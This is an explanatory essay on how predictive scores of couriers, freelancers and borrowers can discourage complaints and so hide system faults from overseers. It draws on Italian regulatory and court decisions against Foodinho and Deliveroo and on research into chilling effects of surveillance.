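# Predictive scoring of people and the loss of honest feedback to automated systems

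## Scores, complaints and what an overseer needs to know

Predictive scoring means computing a number or rank from data about a person and using it to forecast what that person will do, or to decide how to treat them. Lenders score borrowers, landlords score tenants, and delivery platforms score their couriers. Some review platforms score reviewers by how often they agree with the final group verdict, a practice called consensus-based scoring. All these systems make mistakes, and the people they score are often the first to notice. If those people think complaining could lower their score, they have a reason to keep quiet, and whoever runs the system may never hear about the mistake.

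Foodinho, the Glovo group's Italian company, used a score to decide which couriers could book shifts first. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision of Italy's data protection authority, describes the score in detail. New shifts opened for booking at four in the afternoon on Mondays and Thursdays, and couriers with high scores booked first. An imaginary courier in Florence, who delivers meals through the Glovo app, may find the busy weekend dinner shifts full by the time her turn comes. She has also found a fault in the app. It plans deliveries across a bridge that has closed to traffic, so every trip to one district takes ten minutes longer than the app expects. The bridge is also imaginary, but GRC World Forums reported that the authority had told Foodinho to check the accuracy of its route mapping and of its estimated and actual delivery times.

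Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work, or to discipline workers. Its most severe sanction is deactivation, in which the platform suspends or removes a worker's account. An overseer is the person or body responsible for noticing and correcting faults in such a system. For this courier, that means Foodinho's operations staff and, ultimately, the data protection authority. A feedback channel is any way for affected people to tell an overseer that something is wrong, such as a support chat, an appeal, a rating, a survey or a strike. Misalignment is a gap between what an automated system actually pursues and what its overseer, or the people it affects, want from it. In this example, Foodinho wants food delivered hot and couriers who turn up, but its software rewards fast trips over a bridge that nobody can cross.

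### How a predictive score is built

A lender who wants to score applicants starts with past data, such as the repayment records of earlier borrowers. The lender then picks an outcome to predict, called the target, such as a missed payment within two years. A model (a formula or program fitted to the past data) turns each new applicant's data into a number. The lender sets a threshold on that number and attaches a consequence to it, such as a refusal or a higher interest rate. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) dates the best-known American version to 1956, when the firm now called FICO devised a three-digit credit score and marketed it as a predictor of default.

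The Florence score had a much simpler model, a weighted sum of four components, each running from 0 to 5:

score = 0.45 × orders delivered + 0.33 × customer rating + 0.17 × work in high-demand shifts + 0.05 × turning up for booked shifts

The data came from the courier's last 28 days on the app, with recent days counting for more. Foodinho then rescaled the results across all its couriers in the city, so small differences between them could become large ones. If the lowest result was 4 and the highest was 5, they became 0 and 5, and a 4.2 became a 1.

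Suppose the closed bridge slows the courier's trips, so that her "orders delivered" component falls from 3.0 to 2.4 and customers with cold food pull her rating down from 4.0 to 3.5. Under this formula, her score drops by 0.45 × 0.6 plus 0.33 × 0.5, or about 0.44 of a point, before any stretching. None of the four components records the bridge closure, so the company's records show only that she has become slower and less popular.

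The score had no fixed pass mark, because the score a courier needed to get a shift depended on when that shift filled up. Foodinho maintained that couriers could book freely, but Garante Privacy found that many shifts were fully booked, some of them every day in at least Rome and Milan, and concluded that low scorers lost work as a result. It classed the score as profiling, which in EU data protection law includes analysing or predicting someone's performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The Canadian delivery company SkipTheDishes also ranks couriers against others in their zone over a rolling 28 days, according to its *Guide to Preferential scheduling and order assignment*.

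An overseer wants a score to measure something broad, like good service at a bearable cost. Nobody can count that directly, so the designer picks things that the software can count. These choices differ a good deal. Customer ratings made up a third of the Florence score, while SkipTheDishes leaves them out because too few customers respond. Glovo's couriers in Italy could cancel a shift without penalty up to a minute before it began. Its guide for couriers in Nigeria says that cancelling less than six hours ahead lowers the score, as does rejecting orders. Even a low phone battery lowers the score there, because the app sends no orders to a courier whose phone is about to die and she ends the month with fewer deliveries. Glovo's scores therefore partly reflect its own view of what makes a good courier, which differed between the two countries.

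A score sometimes fails to measure what it stands for. Until November 2020, the delivery firm Deliveroo gave Italian couriers with high scores for "reliability" and "participation" first choice of shifts. According to iRel's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna*, trade unions objected that the software counted every absence alike, including strikes and days spent with a sick child. A court in Bologna found the practice discriminatory and ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000, the news service mind (2021) reported. A strike gives a manager planning next month's shifts no reason to consider a courier unreliable, but her attendance record looks the same as if she had overslept.

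A bad target can also produce data that seem to confirm it. *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) describes Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, which police presented as a way to improve community support. The software ranked people higher if they had more contact with the police. Officers then paid more attention to those people, which created more contact and raised their rank again. Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez had no criminal record and entered the system after he was injured in a drive-by shooting. He did not know he was on the list, so he could hardly have complained about it.

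### What a complaint adds

A scoring system measures only what someone thought to include beforehand. Complaints are valuable to an overseer mainly because they let people describe harms for which the database has no column.

Foodinho required couriers to prove their identity with a selfie, and bugs sometimes closed the app during the check. The courier could see that the app had crashed, but the company's servers recorded only a failed attempt, and the account could end up blocked for no good reason. Foodinho halted the checks in July 2022 and resumed them after repairs.

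In October 2022 Sebastian Galassi died after a road accident in Florence during a delivery. A member of staff disabled his account to stop anyone else from using it, and the system automatically sent him a deactivation message. The employee had to pick a reason from a list that did not include death, so they had picked "other". No dashboard would have flagged the message, because the software had worked normally. The regulator began its investigation after newspapers reported the story.

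In July 2023, a report about the courier app's handling of personal data brought inspectors back. They found a second score, a "rating" that the system had been setting at 4.5 for every Italian courier since 2021. The company did not use the rating in Italy and, Garante Privacy found, had learned that it existed only through the inspection. The person who sent the report did not need to know about the rating to prompt the inspection that found it.

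Complaints still have serious defects as evidence. Some are false. A courier who took a long break, for example, may blame the map. Some are strategic, because a person who would gain from a better score has a motive to dispute a correct one, and a customer who wants a refund has a motive to report a meal as missing. People who complain are also seldom a fair sample of the people harmed. They must know that something happened to them, and they tend to have time, confidence and a good command of the support desk's language.

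The harm rate is the share of people whom a system wrongs in a given period, and the report rate is the share of those wronged people who tell the overseer. The number of genuine complaints depends on both rates, so on its own it is a poor measure of harm. But even a single complaint can be an excellent lead. One accurate message about the bridge is enough, because an engineer can check the map in a minute once someone has said where to look.

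People need a way to report what is wrong with a score. Foodinho's couriers in Florence could see how many thumbs up and thumbs down customers had given them, but not which customer or order each one came from. A courier who disagreed could send the support team only a general objection. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, thought this made it extremely hard to contest a rating, and noted that Foodinho had not explained how it handled such objections or what came of them. A courier might suspect that all her bad ratings came from customers across the river, but she would have no way to show it.

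### Voice, exit and self-restraint

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of how failing organisations find out that they are failing. People who are unhappy with a firm, a club or a state can leave it, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of changing it, which he called voice. Exit is easy to count, but managers who see sales fall have to guess why. People who complain give their reasons, but complaining takes effort and may not work. Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman was puzzled that the Nigerian railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. His explanation was that the customers who cared most about quality, and would have fought hardest for it, had moved their goods to the road. He argued that loyalty keeps such people from leaving long enough for them to complain.

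The courier can leave by switching to another app, but the operations team can't learn about a bridge from one more dormant account. Foodinho had signed up 120,857 couriers in Italy since 2016, and about 36,500 of them made at least one delivery in 2022. Borrowers and tenants have a harder time leaving, because a credit or tenant score follows them to the next lender or landlord. The remaining option is to stay and say nothing. This matters most for an overseer, who then has no departure to count and no explanation to read.

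Lawyers use the term "chilling effect" for a related kind of silence, in which people hold back lawful speech or action because they fear being watched, judged or punished for it. The idea developed in American free-speech cases. In *Dombrowski v. Pfister* (1965) the Supreme Court accepted that a prosecution can chill speech whether or not it succeeds. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) a narrow majority rejected a challenge by people who said that army surveillance of civilian politics had inhibited them, because they had shown no specific harm, present or threatened. Those cases concern the state, and the US constitution's free-speech guarantee does not bind a delivery platform. The description of behaviour still applies, though, and so does the difficulty of proof, because speech that never happened leaves no record.

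Citron and Pasquale applied this kind of legal argument to private scoring. They describe a credit card company that treated payments for marriage counselling, therapy or tyre repairs as signs of risk. Defenders of scoring reply that software applies the same rule to everyone, and that more data will correct the occasional unfair inference. Citron and Pasquale answer that outsiders cannot test this, because scorers guard their formulas as trade secrets. They want regulators to be able to test scoring systems, individuals to have a meaningful chance to challenge bad results, and human reviewers to respond to serious concerns. They argue mainly from what is owed to the person scored, but the same safeguards would help the overseer, because every successful challenge reveals a fault. Secrecy may also discourage complaints, because a person who cannot see what lowers her score cannot rule out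 that complaining does.

Tijmen Schep, a technology critic and privacy designer, named the broader worry "social cooling". In a talk of that title, Schep (2017) argued that data brokers' reputation scores were breeding self-censorship and an aversion to risk. According to his website, Social Cooling, companies turn data into scores, people realise that the scores affect their chances, and they change their behaviour to score better. He compares the result to global warming because it is gradual and few people notice it. One of his examples is a scheme that scored doctors in New York. Those who tried to help patients with advanced cancer had more deaths on their record and so lower scores, while doctors who did not try scored well. The example illustrates how a target can mislead, but anecdotes and headlines are weak evidence that whole societies are speaking less freely, so social cooling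 is best treated as a hypothesis.

Some of the restraint that scores produce is welcome. Jean Tirole's *Digital Dystopia* models a public social score and finds that it can make people behave better towards others, because they care more about their image, though it can also lead them to do too much or too little for show. If a score leads a courier to stop skipping shifts she has booked, her colleagues benefit. Scores become a problem when they lead people to stop reporting faults.

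Morales and Samahita (2023), in *Can Social Pressure Stifle Free Speech?*, distinguish conformity, where people under pressure change the view they state in public, from silence, where they state none. A dissatisfied courier who stays silent by ignoring the company's survey leaves a gap that a careful analyst might notice. If she conforms by ticking "satisfied" to be safe, she adds a false entry that looks like the true ones.

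### The claim in four links

The argument that scoring starves overseers of honest feedback is a chain:

1. Scoring raises the cost of complaint.
2. People therefore complain less.
3. The overseer misreads the silence as a sign that little is wrong.
4. The fault persists.

Each link needs its own evidence, and it is easy to slip from one to the next without any.

None of the four components of the Florence formula counted messages to the support desk. If complaining harmed the courier, it did so indirectly, through lost delivery time or her own suspicion of a system she could not inspect. A penalty that people only believe exists may silence them as effectively as a real one, but the two require different proof and different remedies.

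To show that scoring makes people complain less, a researcher has to compare people who suffered similar harm but are scored differently. A low number of complaints is not enough evidence, because a well-run system also receives few.

Foodinho argued that its human supervision was meaningful, citing an expert report that found 198 manual changes to couriers' scores and shifts across Italy in one week. Garante Privacy thought the figure far too small for a fleet of thousands. The number alone doesn't establish either view, because it could come from a system that makes few errors or from one whose errors seldom reach a person able to correct them.

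Faults often persist even after someone has reported them. In June 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million, in part because couriers had no proper means to state their view or contest automated decisions, according to Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*. The company went to court over that order. In November 2024 the authority fined it another €5 million, and the violations again included the lack of a means to contest decisions, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024). The company had by then had the complaint in writing for three years, from a regulator with the power to fine it. So anyone who blames a lasting fault on missing complaints must also show that the overseer would have acted on them.

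## How a score can punish complaining

The courier in Florence who knows about the closed bridge has to decide whether to report it. If she thinks only of her own interests, an inequality describes her choice. She speaks if

q·B > s·L + K

On the left, q is the chance that complaining helps and B is what she gains if it does. On the right, s is her estimate of the chance that complaining lowers her score, L is what she would lose from a lower score, and K is the effort of complaining.

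Suppose a courier thinks a message to the support desk has a one-in-ten chance of getting the map corrected (q = 0.1). The correction would be worth €200 to her (B), and writing the message takes €5 worth of her time (K). Without a score, she expects to gain €20 at a cost of €5, so she writes. If a score decides which shifts she can book, she also has to consider whether complaining will lower it. She thinks there is a 2% chance that it will (s = 0.02), and a lower score would cost her €1,000 in lost shifts (L). This risk adds €20 to her expected cost, bringing it to €25. That is more than the €20 she expects to gain, so she doesn't write. These numbers are invented, and real couriers may never do such a sum.

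With these figures, she stays silent once s exceeds 1.5%, so even a slight suspicion that the company punishes complaints is enough to stop her. The result also depends on how much a person needs the work. A student who delivers only on Fridays might lose €100 from a lower score instead of €1,000. His total cost is €7, so he writes the message. The same score therefore discourages complaints most among the people who live off the app, who also tend to know most about its faults.

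B covers only the benefit to the person who complains. If fifty couriers use the bridge and the correction is worth €200 to each, a one-in-ten chance of getting it is worth €1,000 to the group. But it is worth only €20 to the courier who complains, which is less than the €25 cost she would bear. Some people complain anyway, out of anger or a sense of duty, and the inequality doesn't account for them.

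A score can increase the expected loss, s·L, in at least four ways.

### The complaint itself counts

Fiverr, an online marketplace where freelancers sell services such as design and video editing, gives each freelancer a "success score". One component of the score is "conflict-free orders". According to Fiverr's *The success score, explained*, this component is based on unresolved issues with delivery times and cancellation requests, and on the number of disputes that had to go to customer support.

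Suppose a client wants a second logo for the price of one. The designer can refuse, and if the two cannot agree, Fiverr's *How cancellations work for freelancers* advises contacting customer support. That is sensible, but the conflict component counts it. Cancelling the order can also hurt the designer, because Fiverr considers all cancellations when it evaluates a freelancer, although unavoidable ones weigh less. Long arguments over revisions are risky too. Advice on Fiverr's community site warns that too many rounds of revisions can start to signal friction. To avoid these risks, the designer may well draw the second logo for no extra pay.

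Fiverr has a good reason to count disputes. Freelancers who miss deadlines or deliver poor work probably get into more of them, and future clients would want to know that. But a count of escalated disputes rises whether or not the freelancer was at fault. Fairwork, a research project that rates working conditions on platforms, gave Fiverr credit because Fiverr's terms describe the support channel and explain how freelancers can appeal when a client rejects their work. Yet using that channel can count against them. The component covers disputes with clients, though, so it isn't evidence that freelancers are penalized for reporting bugs in Fiverr's own software.

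Other scores can also penalize people for complaining or disagreeing. Tenant screening can pick up the court record of a dispute with a landlord, and consensus-based scoring lowers a reviewer's score for disagreeing with the group.

### The score counts something that goes with dissent

A score can also penalise dissent without recording a single complaint. A Deliveroo booking system did this to couriers who went on strike. Three local unions belonging to the CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, sued in December 2019. The Tribunale di Bologna, a court in Bologna, found the system discriminatory on 31 December 2020, and its order describes the system in detail.

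Every Monday, riders could book work sessions for the following week. The 15% with the best statistics got access to the calendar at 11:00, the next 25% at 15:00, and everyone else at 17:00. Antonio Prisco, a rider who had been in all three groups, testified that a rider could book as many as 40 hours in the first group, between 13 and 17 in the second, and one or two, or sometimes none, in the third.

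Two measures decided a rider's group:

- Reliability fell when a rider booked a session and did not log in within its first 15 minutes. The app checked the rider's location, so logging in meant being inside the delivery zone.
- Participation depended on how often a rider was available between 20:00 and 22:00 from Friday to Sunday, when most people order food.

Joining a strike during a booked session lowered a rider's reliability score. If the strike fell on a weekend evening, when it would hurt the company most, the rider's participation score could fall as well.

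The unions said that cancelling with less than 24 hours' notice damaged a rider's statistics, and Deliveroo denied it. But Deliveroo told riders on its own website that a late cancellation brought that day into the 14 days used for the calculation and could lower their statistics. Prisco said that late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him from the second group to the third. Deliveroo's only witness, Martino Madelli, insisted that late cancellations did not affect reliability but conceded that they could lower participation. The company never explained to the court how it calculated the statistics. The judge, Chiara Zompì, concluded that a late cancellation could harm a rider, at least through the participation measure.

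Riders could have protected their statistics by cancelling more than a day ahead. Zompì pointed out that this would have given Deliveroo time to replace them, so the strike would have achieved nothing. Deliveroo also suggested that a rider who did not want to work could log in and deliver no orders. She answered that strikers would then have to turn up at their workplace to strike.

Deliveroo's main defence was that it treated all riders alike, without knowing or wanting to know why they had missed a session. Zompì found that this identical treatment was itself discriminatory. In Italian and EU law, indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Italy's highest court had already held that the protection of personal convictions extends to union activity. A rule that penalises a striker the same way as someone who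 skipped work on a whim takes future work away from the striker for using a constitutional right. She applied the same reasoning to riders who were ill or caring for a sick child.

She also found that Deliveroo could take reasons into account when it chose to. Its staff restored a rider's statistics in two situations: when an accident stopped the rider from continuing with consecutive shifts, and when the site crashed. The unions had alleged that Deliveroo introduced priority booking just as riders began to organise strikes in 2017 and 2018. Zompì did not have to decide whether Deliveroo meant to punish the riders, because indirect discrimination does not depend on intent.

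The court awarded the unions €50,000 and ordered Deliveroo to publish the ruling on its website and an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. Deliveroo had dropped priority booking on 2 November 2020, during the case, and argued that nothing remained to dispute. Zompì disagreed, because the unions had also asked for a finding and for damages. After the ruling, a spokesperson called the system "a historic optional booking model" that Deliveroo did not use in Italy or other markets, according to Vice's *Court Rules Deliveroo Used 'Discriminatory' Algorithm*. Booking was optional in that riders could also log in without it if a zone had a free slot, but Prisco said he had never found one.

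Commentators, including iRel and Purificato (2021) in *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm*, often call the software in this case "Frank". Deliveroo told the court that Frank was a different program, which assigned orders and had nothing to do with the booking statistics.

The case also offers some evidence that riders held back. Silvia Simoncini, a union official, testified that whenever her union proposed a strike, riders objected that they would lose future work as well as the day's pay. She was an interested witness reporting what others had told her, and nobody can count the strikes that did not take place. But the riders' fear closely fits the booking rules. By Prisco's figures, a rider who dropped from the second group to the third lost at least eleven hours of work a week, which is a large value of L for a single evening's protest. This evidence concerns only strikes, which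 are public and cost riders pay. It does not show that writing to the support desk lowered riders' statistics.

### The person complained about gives the rating

On many platforms, customers rate the workers who might complain about them. Management researchers Lindsey Cameron and Hatim Rahman studied how workers deal with this. Cameron spent three years as a driver and passenger on a ride-hailing platform, and Rahman spent four as a worker and client on a freelancing site. They also interviewed workers and customers, and read private messages that freelancers and clients exchanged during projects.

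Kellogg Insight's *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their "Digital Boss"* (2022) reports that workers had the most power to resist before a job began, when the customer could not yet rate them. Drivers cancelled on passengers who seemed unpleasant, and some freelancers demanded five stars as a condition of taking the work. Once a job was under way, workers became very careful. Some offered a discount in return for a high rating, and others dropped a project that was going badly and gave up their pay to avoid a bad score. They complained openly only after the job was over, by filing a dispute or giving the customer a low rating in return, and neither was likely to get a bad rating changed.

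Most of these tactics solve the worker's problem, but the platform doesn't learn what it was. When a driver cancels on an abusive passenger, the platform records only a cancellation, and the passenger orders another car. If the driver objects during the ride, the passenger can retaliate with a one-star rating.

Customers can cause this without malice. *Who Gets Blamed for the Blackout?*, by Hasan and Hasan (2026), draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, where power cuts and internet failures often interrupt work. They described 65 incidents in which a power cut, a lost connection, a broken device or an illness disrupted work, and 21 of these led to a lasting penalty. In 17 of the 21, the penalty came through a client, who usually left or hired someone else. One freelancer, Junaid Hasan, lost his power and then his connection just as a project was due. He told the client what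 had happened and got a bad review, he thought because the explanation sounded like a lie. The rating stayed on his profile without the reason for it. An experience like this gives a worker some reason not to explain the next disruption.

### Nobody knows the rules

Workers who know that complaints do not affect their score can set s to zero. When the company keeps the rules secret, workers have to guess whether complaints count. In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) studied how freelancers coped with a secret score on one labour platform. Over more than three years, he drew on interviews, archival data and his own observations as a registered user.

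The platform's scoring system was fairly open at first. According to Gaskell, in *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*, it based a freelancer's score on clients' ratings of each project, giving more weight to more valuable projects. Freelancers found this easy to game, and nearly all of them ended up close to five stars, so clients could not use the ratings to choose between them. The platform then switched to an algorithm with undisclosed criteria, and far fewer freelancers received the highest scores.

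Rahman describes the effects in Marxist Sociology Blog's *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021). When a project ended, some freelancers' scores rose, some stayed the same, and some fell even though the freelancer could see nothing wrong with the job. One of the most successful freelancers compared it to getting a grade in a class without knowing the criteria. Those who thought they had worked out the formula could not confirm it, because the algorithm had changed or seemed to work differently for someone else. Freelancers could not appeal or find out more. Rahman calls this an invisible cage, a form of control in which workers cannot predict the criteria for success or how those criteria will change.

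Some freelancers responded by experimenting with ways to raise their scores. Others restricted what they did on the platform. The choice depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their score had already dropped. Gaskell reports that highly rated freelancers who earned much of their income there tended to experiment if their score had recently fallen. If it had not, they tended to restrict their activity to protect it, for instance by moving clients off the platform as soon as they could. The platform could suspend them for that, but work done elsewhere could not lower their score. Even people whose scores had never changed were, in Rahman's words, "very much on edge".

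These freelancers restricted their own conduct because of a score they did not understand. We can plausibly infer that they also complained less, since a person who turns down projects to protect a score has little reason to risk it in an argument with a client or the platform. But the platform also offered no appeal, which brings q close to zero, so a freelancer might have stayed silent simply because nobody would have answered.

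In the Bangladeshi interviews, freelancers described 36 incidents in which their ranking fell or the platform restricted their account. In 27 of them, they blamed rules they could not see and could not point to any particular event. One man, whose Fiverr profile the company had banned several times, blamed the bans on his being from Bangladesh. Another believed that Fiverr's algorithm treats a long absence as a sign that a freelancer has left. Either may be right. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, lists several reasons why a freelancer's bookings might stop, including falling demand, a change in what clients want, an edit to the profile and intervention by the platform. The worker usually sees only that the bookings have stopped. If this happens in the week after she complains, she can easily conclude that the complaint was the cause, and she may tell her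 colleagues so.

Companies keep their formulas secret partly because people cheat, as freelancers on the platform Rahman studied had. Wang notes that EU rules require online platforms to explain their main ranking criteria, but not to reveal details that would help people game them. A company could still tell workers that complaints do not affect their score without revealing much about what does.

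Published terms do not always help. *Inside the Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2024) quotes the user agreement of a platform that Rahman calls TalentFinder. The agreement allowed the company to remove any feedback "inconsistent with the business interests of TalentFinder". None of the people he interviewed mentioned having read it.

### When a score leaves complaints alone or encourages them

The inequality also implies that scoring does not deter people from complaining when a complaint cannot move them into a lower group. When Prisco testified against Deliveroo's booking system, he was already in the 17:00 group, so the statistics could not move him any lower. One witness proves little, but any system that sorts people into a few broad groups will leave some of them undeterred, either because they are already in the lowest group or because they are far enough above a cutoff to lose a few points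 without dropping below it.

The risk also disappears if someone else complains. The Bologna unions' lawsuit benefited riders, but it named no rider whom the system had harmed, so it could not appear in any rider's statistics. Deliveroo objected that the unions had not even shown that any riders were members. Zompì replied that the law lets unions sue in their own right when discrimination affects a group whose members nobody can directly identify.

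A score can make some complaints more likely, because it makes an uncorrected mistake more harmful to the person scored. In the bridge example, the courier would write despite her fear of the score if success were worth more than €250 to her. Correcting a wrong score might easily be worth that much if the score decides whether she works 15 hours next week or only 2. This may explain why the workers in Cameron and Rahman's study disputed bad ratings even though they seldom won. A company that scores people could therefore receive many appeals about scores but few complaints about problems like the bridge.

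Speaking up sometimes protects the score. Nine of the 30 Bangladeshi freelancers described explaining outages to their clients, and it often worked. Moniruzzaman Khan, a web developer whose village home lost power about once an hour, missed deadlines but kept his clients by telling them why. This worked because the clients believed him and were free to be lenient.

Low expectations can also keep people quiet, even without a score. If the courier thinks the support desk has only a one-in-fifty chance of fixing the map, her expected gain is €4. Writing the message costs €5, so she would stay quiet even if the score were abolished.

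Deliveroo staff could correct a rider's statistics after a site crash or certain accidents, so riders had a good reason to report those. A rider with a fever or a grievance gained nothing by explaining it because, according to Madelli's testimony, the company's procedures did not allow it to consider any other case.

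## What people stop saying when they are monitored

The courier's inequality predicts that people will say less when speaking might harm them. Unmade complaints leave no record, so most researchers have measured something related. Some count the web pages people read, some ask people what they would be willing to post, and a few count actual posts. Only the last group measures speech, and few of those posts are complaints to someone who could fix a fault.

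### Reading and searching

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed PRISM, a programme that collected data from nine American internet companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook. The collection had gone on for years, but the public learned about it all at once, so researchers could compare what people did online before and after.

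Penney, who studies law and technology, did this for Wikipedia in *Chilling Effects* (2016). He took the keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security lists under "terrorism" for monitoring social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and found 48 matching English-language articles. He then counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totaled more than 81 million. Reading these articles is legal, so avoiding them out of fear would be a chilling effect.

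Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million after them, or 19%. Averages can't distinguish a sudden drop from a slow decline that had already begun. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend line before an event and another after it:

views in month t = a + b·t + c·(1 after the disclosures, 0 before) + d·(months since the disclosures)

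Here a is the starting level, b is the normal monthly growth, c is the sudden change in June 2013, and d is the change in monthly growth from then on. If the news frightened readers away, c should be negative. If readers kept leaving afterwards, d should be negative too.

With all 48 articles, the sudden drop (c) was about 995,000 views, roughly a third of the May total, and the change in the monthly trend (d) was not statistically significant. The article on Hamas had a large influence on this result. It usually had about 72,000 views a month, but it had 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting in Gaza. Without it, the sudden drop was about 694,000 views, just under 25%, and a monthly gain of 41,421 views before the drop became a monthly loss of 26,092 after it. The lasting decline appears only when that article is left out.

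Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by 15% that June, which leaves about ten percentage points that could be due to surveillance. Penney had no true control group, since anyone online could have heard the news. He used comparison articles instead, including some on infrastructure, such as "Bridge" and "Port authority", and these showed no significant change. This gives some support to the surveillance explanation, but articles about bridges would not reveal a change in interest in terrorism. Two bombs had gone off at the Boston Marathon in April 2013, and part of the June drop may be readers losing interest in that attack.

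Alex Marthews, who runs a privacy advocacy group, and Catherine Tucker, a professor at MIT, studied Google searches for 282 terms in the US and its ten largest trading partners during 2013 (*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, 2015). Close to 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the US government or with a friend. After that year's disclosures about NSA surveillance, Google's index of search volume fell by roughly 10% for terms that raters thought likely to cause trouble with the government. Tucker put the fall within the US at around 5% in an earlier summary, printed in Wittes's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (2014).

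Google's index runs from 0 to 100 and reflects a term's share of all searches, so it doesn't show how many searches disappeared. Some Twitter users took the paper to mean that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called that "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change.

These figures can't be used to estimate the effect on complaints. Someone who skips an article on dirty bombs gives up very little, so even a faint worry can be enough to deter them. A courier who wants a map corrected has more to gain from speaking, which should make her harder to deter. But she also faces a more definite loss, because her score determines her shifts for the next week, while nobody had told Wikipedia's readers that reading would harm them.

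### What people say they would post

Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher, published an experiment on speech itself in 2016. She reminded 121 of her 255 participants, all American adults, that the NSA monitors what citizens do online, choosing the 121 at random. She then showed all 255 a made-up Facebook post about US airstrikes against Islamic State, and they rated how likely they were to comment on it, share it, like it or write their own post on the subject. They also said whether they supported the airstrikes, what they thought most Americans believed, and whether they considered online surveillance justified.

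The reminder made no detectable difference by itself, or when Stoycheff took into account whether people thought they were in the minority. A pattern appeared only when she also considered their views on surveillance. Among people who had read the reminder and thought surveillance was justified, those who believed that most Americans disagreed with them were less willing to post. This effect depends on three factors at once and comes from a sample of 255, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The participants were also rating a hypothetical post on a scale from 0 to 10, which is quite different from deciding to keep quiet.

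By contrast, in an earlier survey that Krueger published in 2005, people with minority opinions who thought the government was monitoring the internet took part in online politics more than others did. Monitoring may have provoked them, or activists may be most likely to suspect it.

Surveys that ask people about self-censorship produce much larger numbers. Penney's *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,200 American social media users, conducted a few months after the news that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from more than 87 million Facebook profiles. In the survey, 42% said the scandal had changed how they behaved on Facebook, and 25% said they now censored their own posts. These answers are about real behaviour, but they depend on people's memories and their own explanations for what they did. Asking whether a scandal made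 someone more careful is also a somewhat leading question.

### What people do post

Copyright holders use bots to find their material on Twitter and send takedown notices. Matias, Mou and colleagues (2023), in *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?*, followed 9,818 accounts that received notices and about 5.2 million of their tweets. On average, the accounts' daily number of tweets had been rising before the notice and fell afterwards. In an earlier talk, Matias said the decline continued through all 42 days his team examined, and suggested fear and awareness of surveillance as possible reasons, according to Joho the Blog's *Nathan Matias on The Social impact of real-time algorithm decisions*.

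Of all the research on online speech, this study comes closest to scoring, because an automated system reacts to something a particular person did and that person then says less. Its main weakness is that people are more likely to get a notice when they are posting a lot. An account that had a busy fortnight and then went back to normal would show the same rise and fall without any fear, and an interrupted time series can't rule this out on its own. A count of tweets also doesn't show whether people held back lawful speech or just stopped posting other people's films.

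*Legal Threats and Online Dissent* (Magesan, Morales and Muço, 2026) studies a 2020 Turkish law that required social media companies to open local offices and give the government user data on request. The study tracked more than 700 Twitter users and 7 million posts, and compared people who had publicly criticised the law with people it was unlikely to affect, such as celebrities. Once the law took effect, dissenters and political exiles posted 15 to 20% fewer tweets. The comparison isn't perfect, because celebrities and dissidents have different reasons to tweet, but it controls for anything that changed for all Turkish users at once.

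The platforms' compliance with the law was limited, so Magesan and colleagues conclude that people were reacting to enforcement they expected. The effect faded in the long run. In the courier's inequality, s (the estimated risk) would have started high and fallen as users noticed that little was happening to them. Scores might stop silencing people in the same way if people could see that complaining didn't change their scores, but they can't see this when the scores are secret.

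### Hidden methods in a phone factory

In a workplace, the person watching can usually also punish. *The Transparency Paradox*, a 2012 paper by the management researcher Ethan Bernstein, reports a field experiment in a large mobile phone factory in southern China, where managers had a clear view of the production lines. Bernstein placed students on the lines as ordinary workers, and they learned that their colleagues had worked out better ways of assembling phones. When a manager came near, the workers switched back to the official method because they found it easier to hide an improvement than to explain it.

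Bernstein then hung curtains around some of the lines, and output on those lines rose by 10 to 15%. The workers had been hiding good news that managers would presumably have welcomed, and people have more reason to hide a complaint.

The experiment covered a few lines in one factory, and curtains may raise output in other ways, such as by sparing a team from interruptions. Managers also didn't learn the hidden methods, since workers behind a curtain could use what they knew without reporting it. An employer who monitors less may therefore get better work but still not hear what is wrong.

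There is much more research on electronic monitoring, and two teams have pooled it. Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but they did find that it increases stress. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 samples and found similar results, with monitoring correlated at about −0.01 with performance, 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and 0.09 with counterproductive work behaviour. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation between people, so these effects are small on average, though the average covers very different kinds of monitoring. Both teams studied performance, stress and attitudes, so their results don't settle whether monitored workers report fewer faults. A slightly less satisfied worker could complain either more or less.

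Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024) describes a survey of 1,273 American workers, 68% of whom reported some form of electronic monitoring. In the survey, 18% thought their organisation used the technology to discourage workers from discussing problems at work, 31% thought it was used to discipline workers, and 42% agreed that it was used to protect health and safety.

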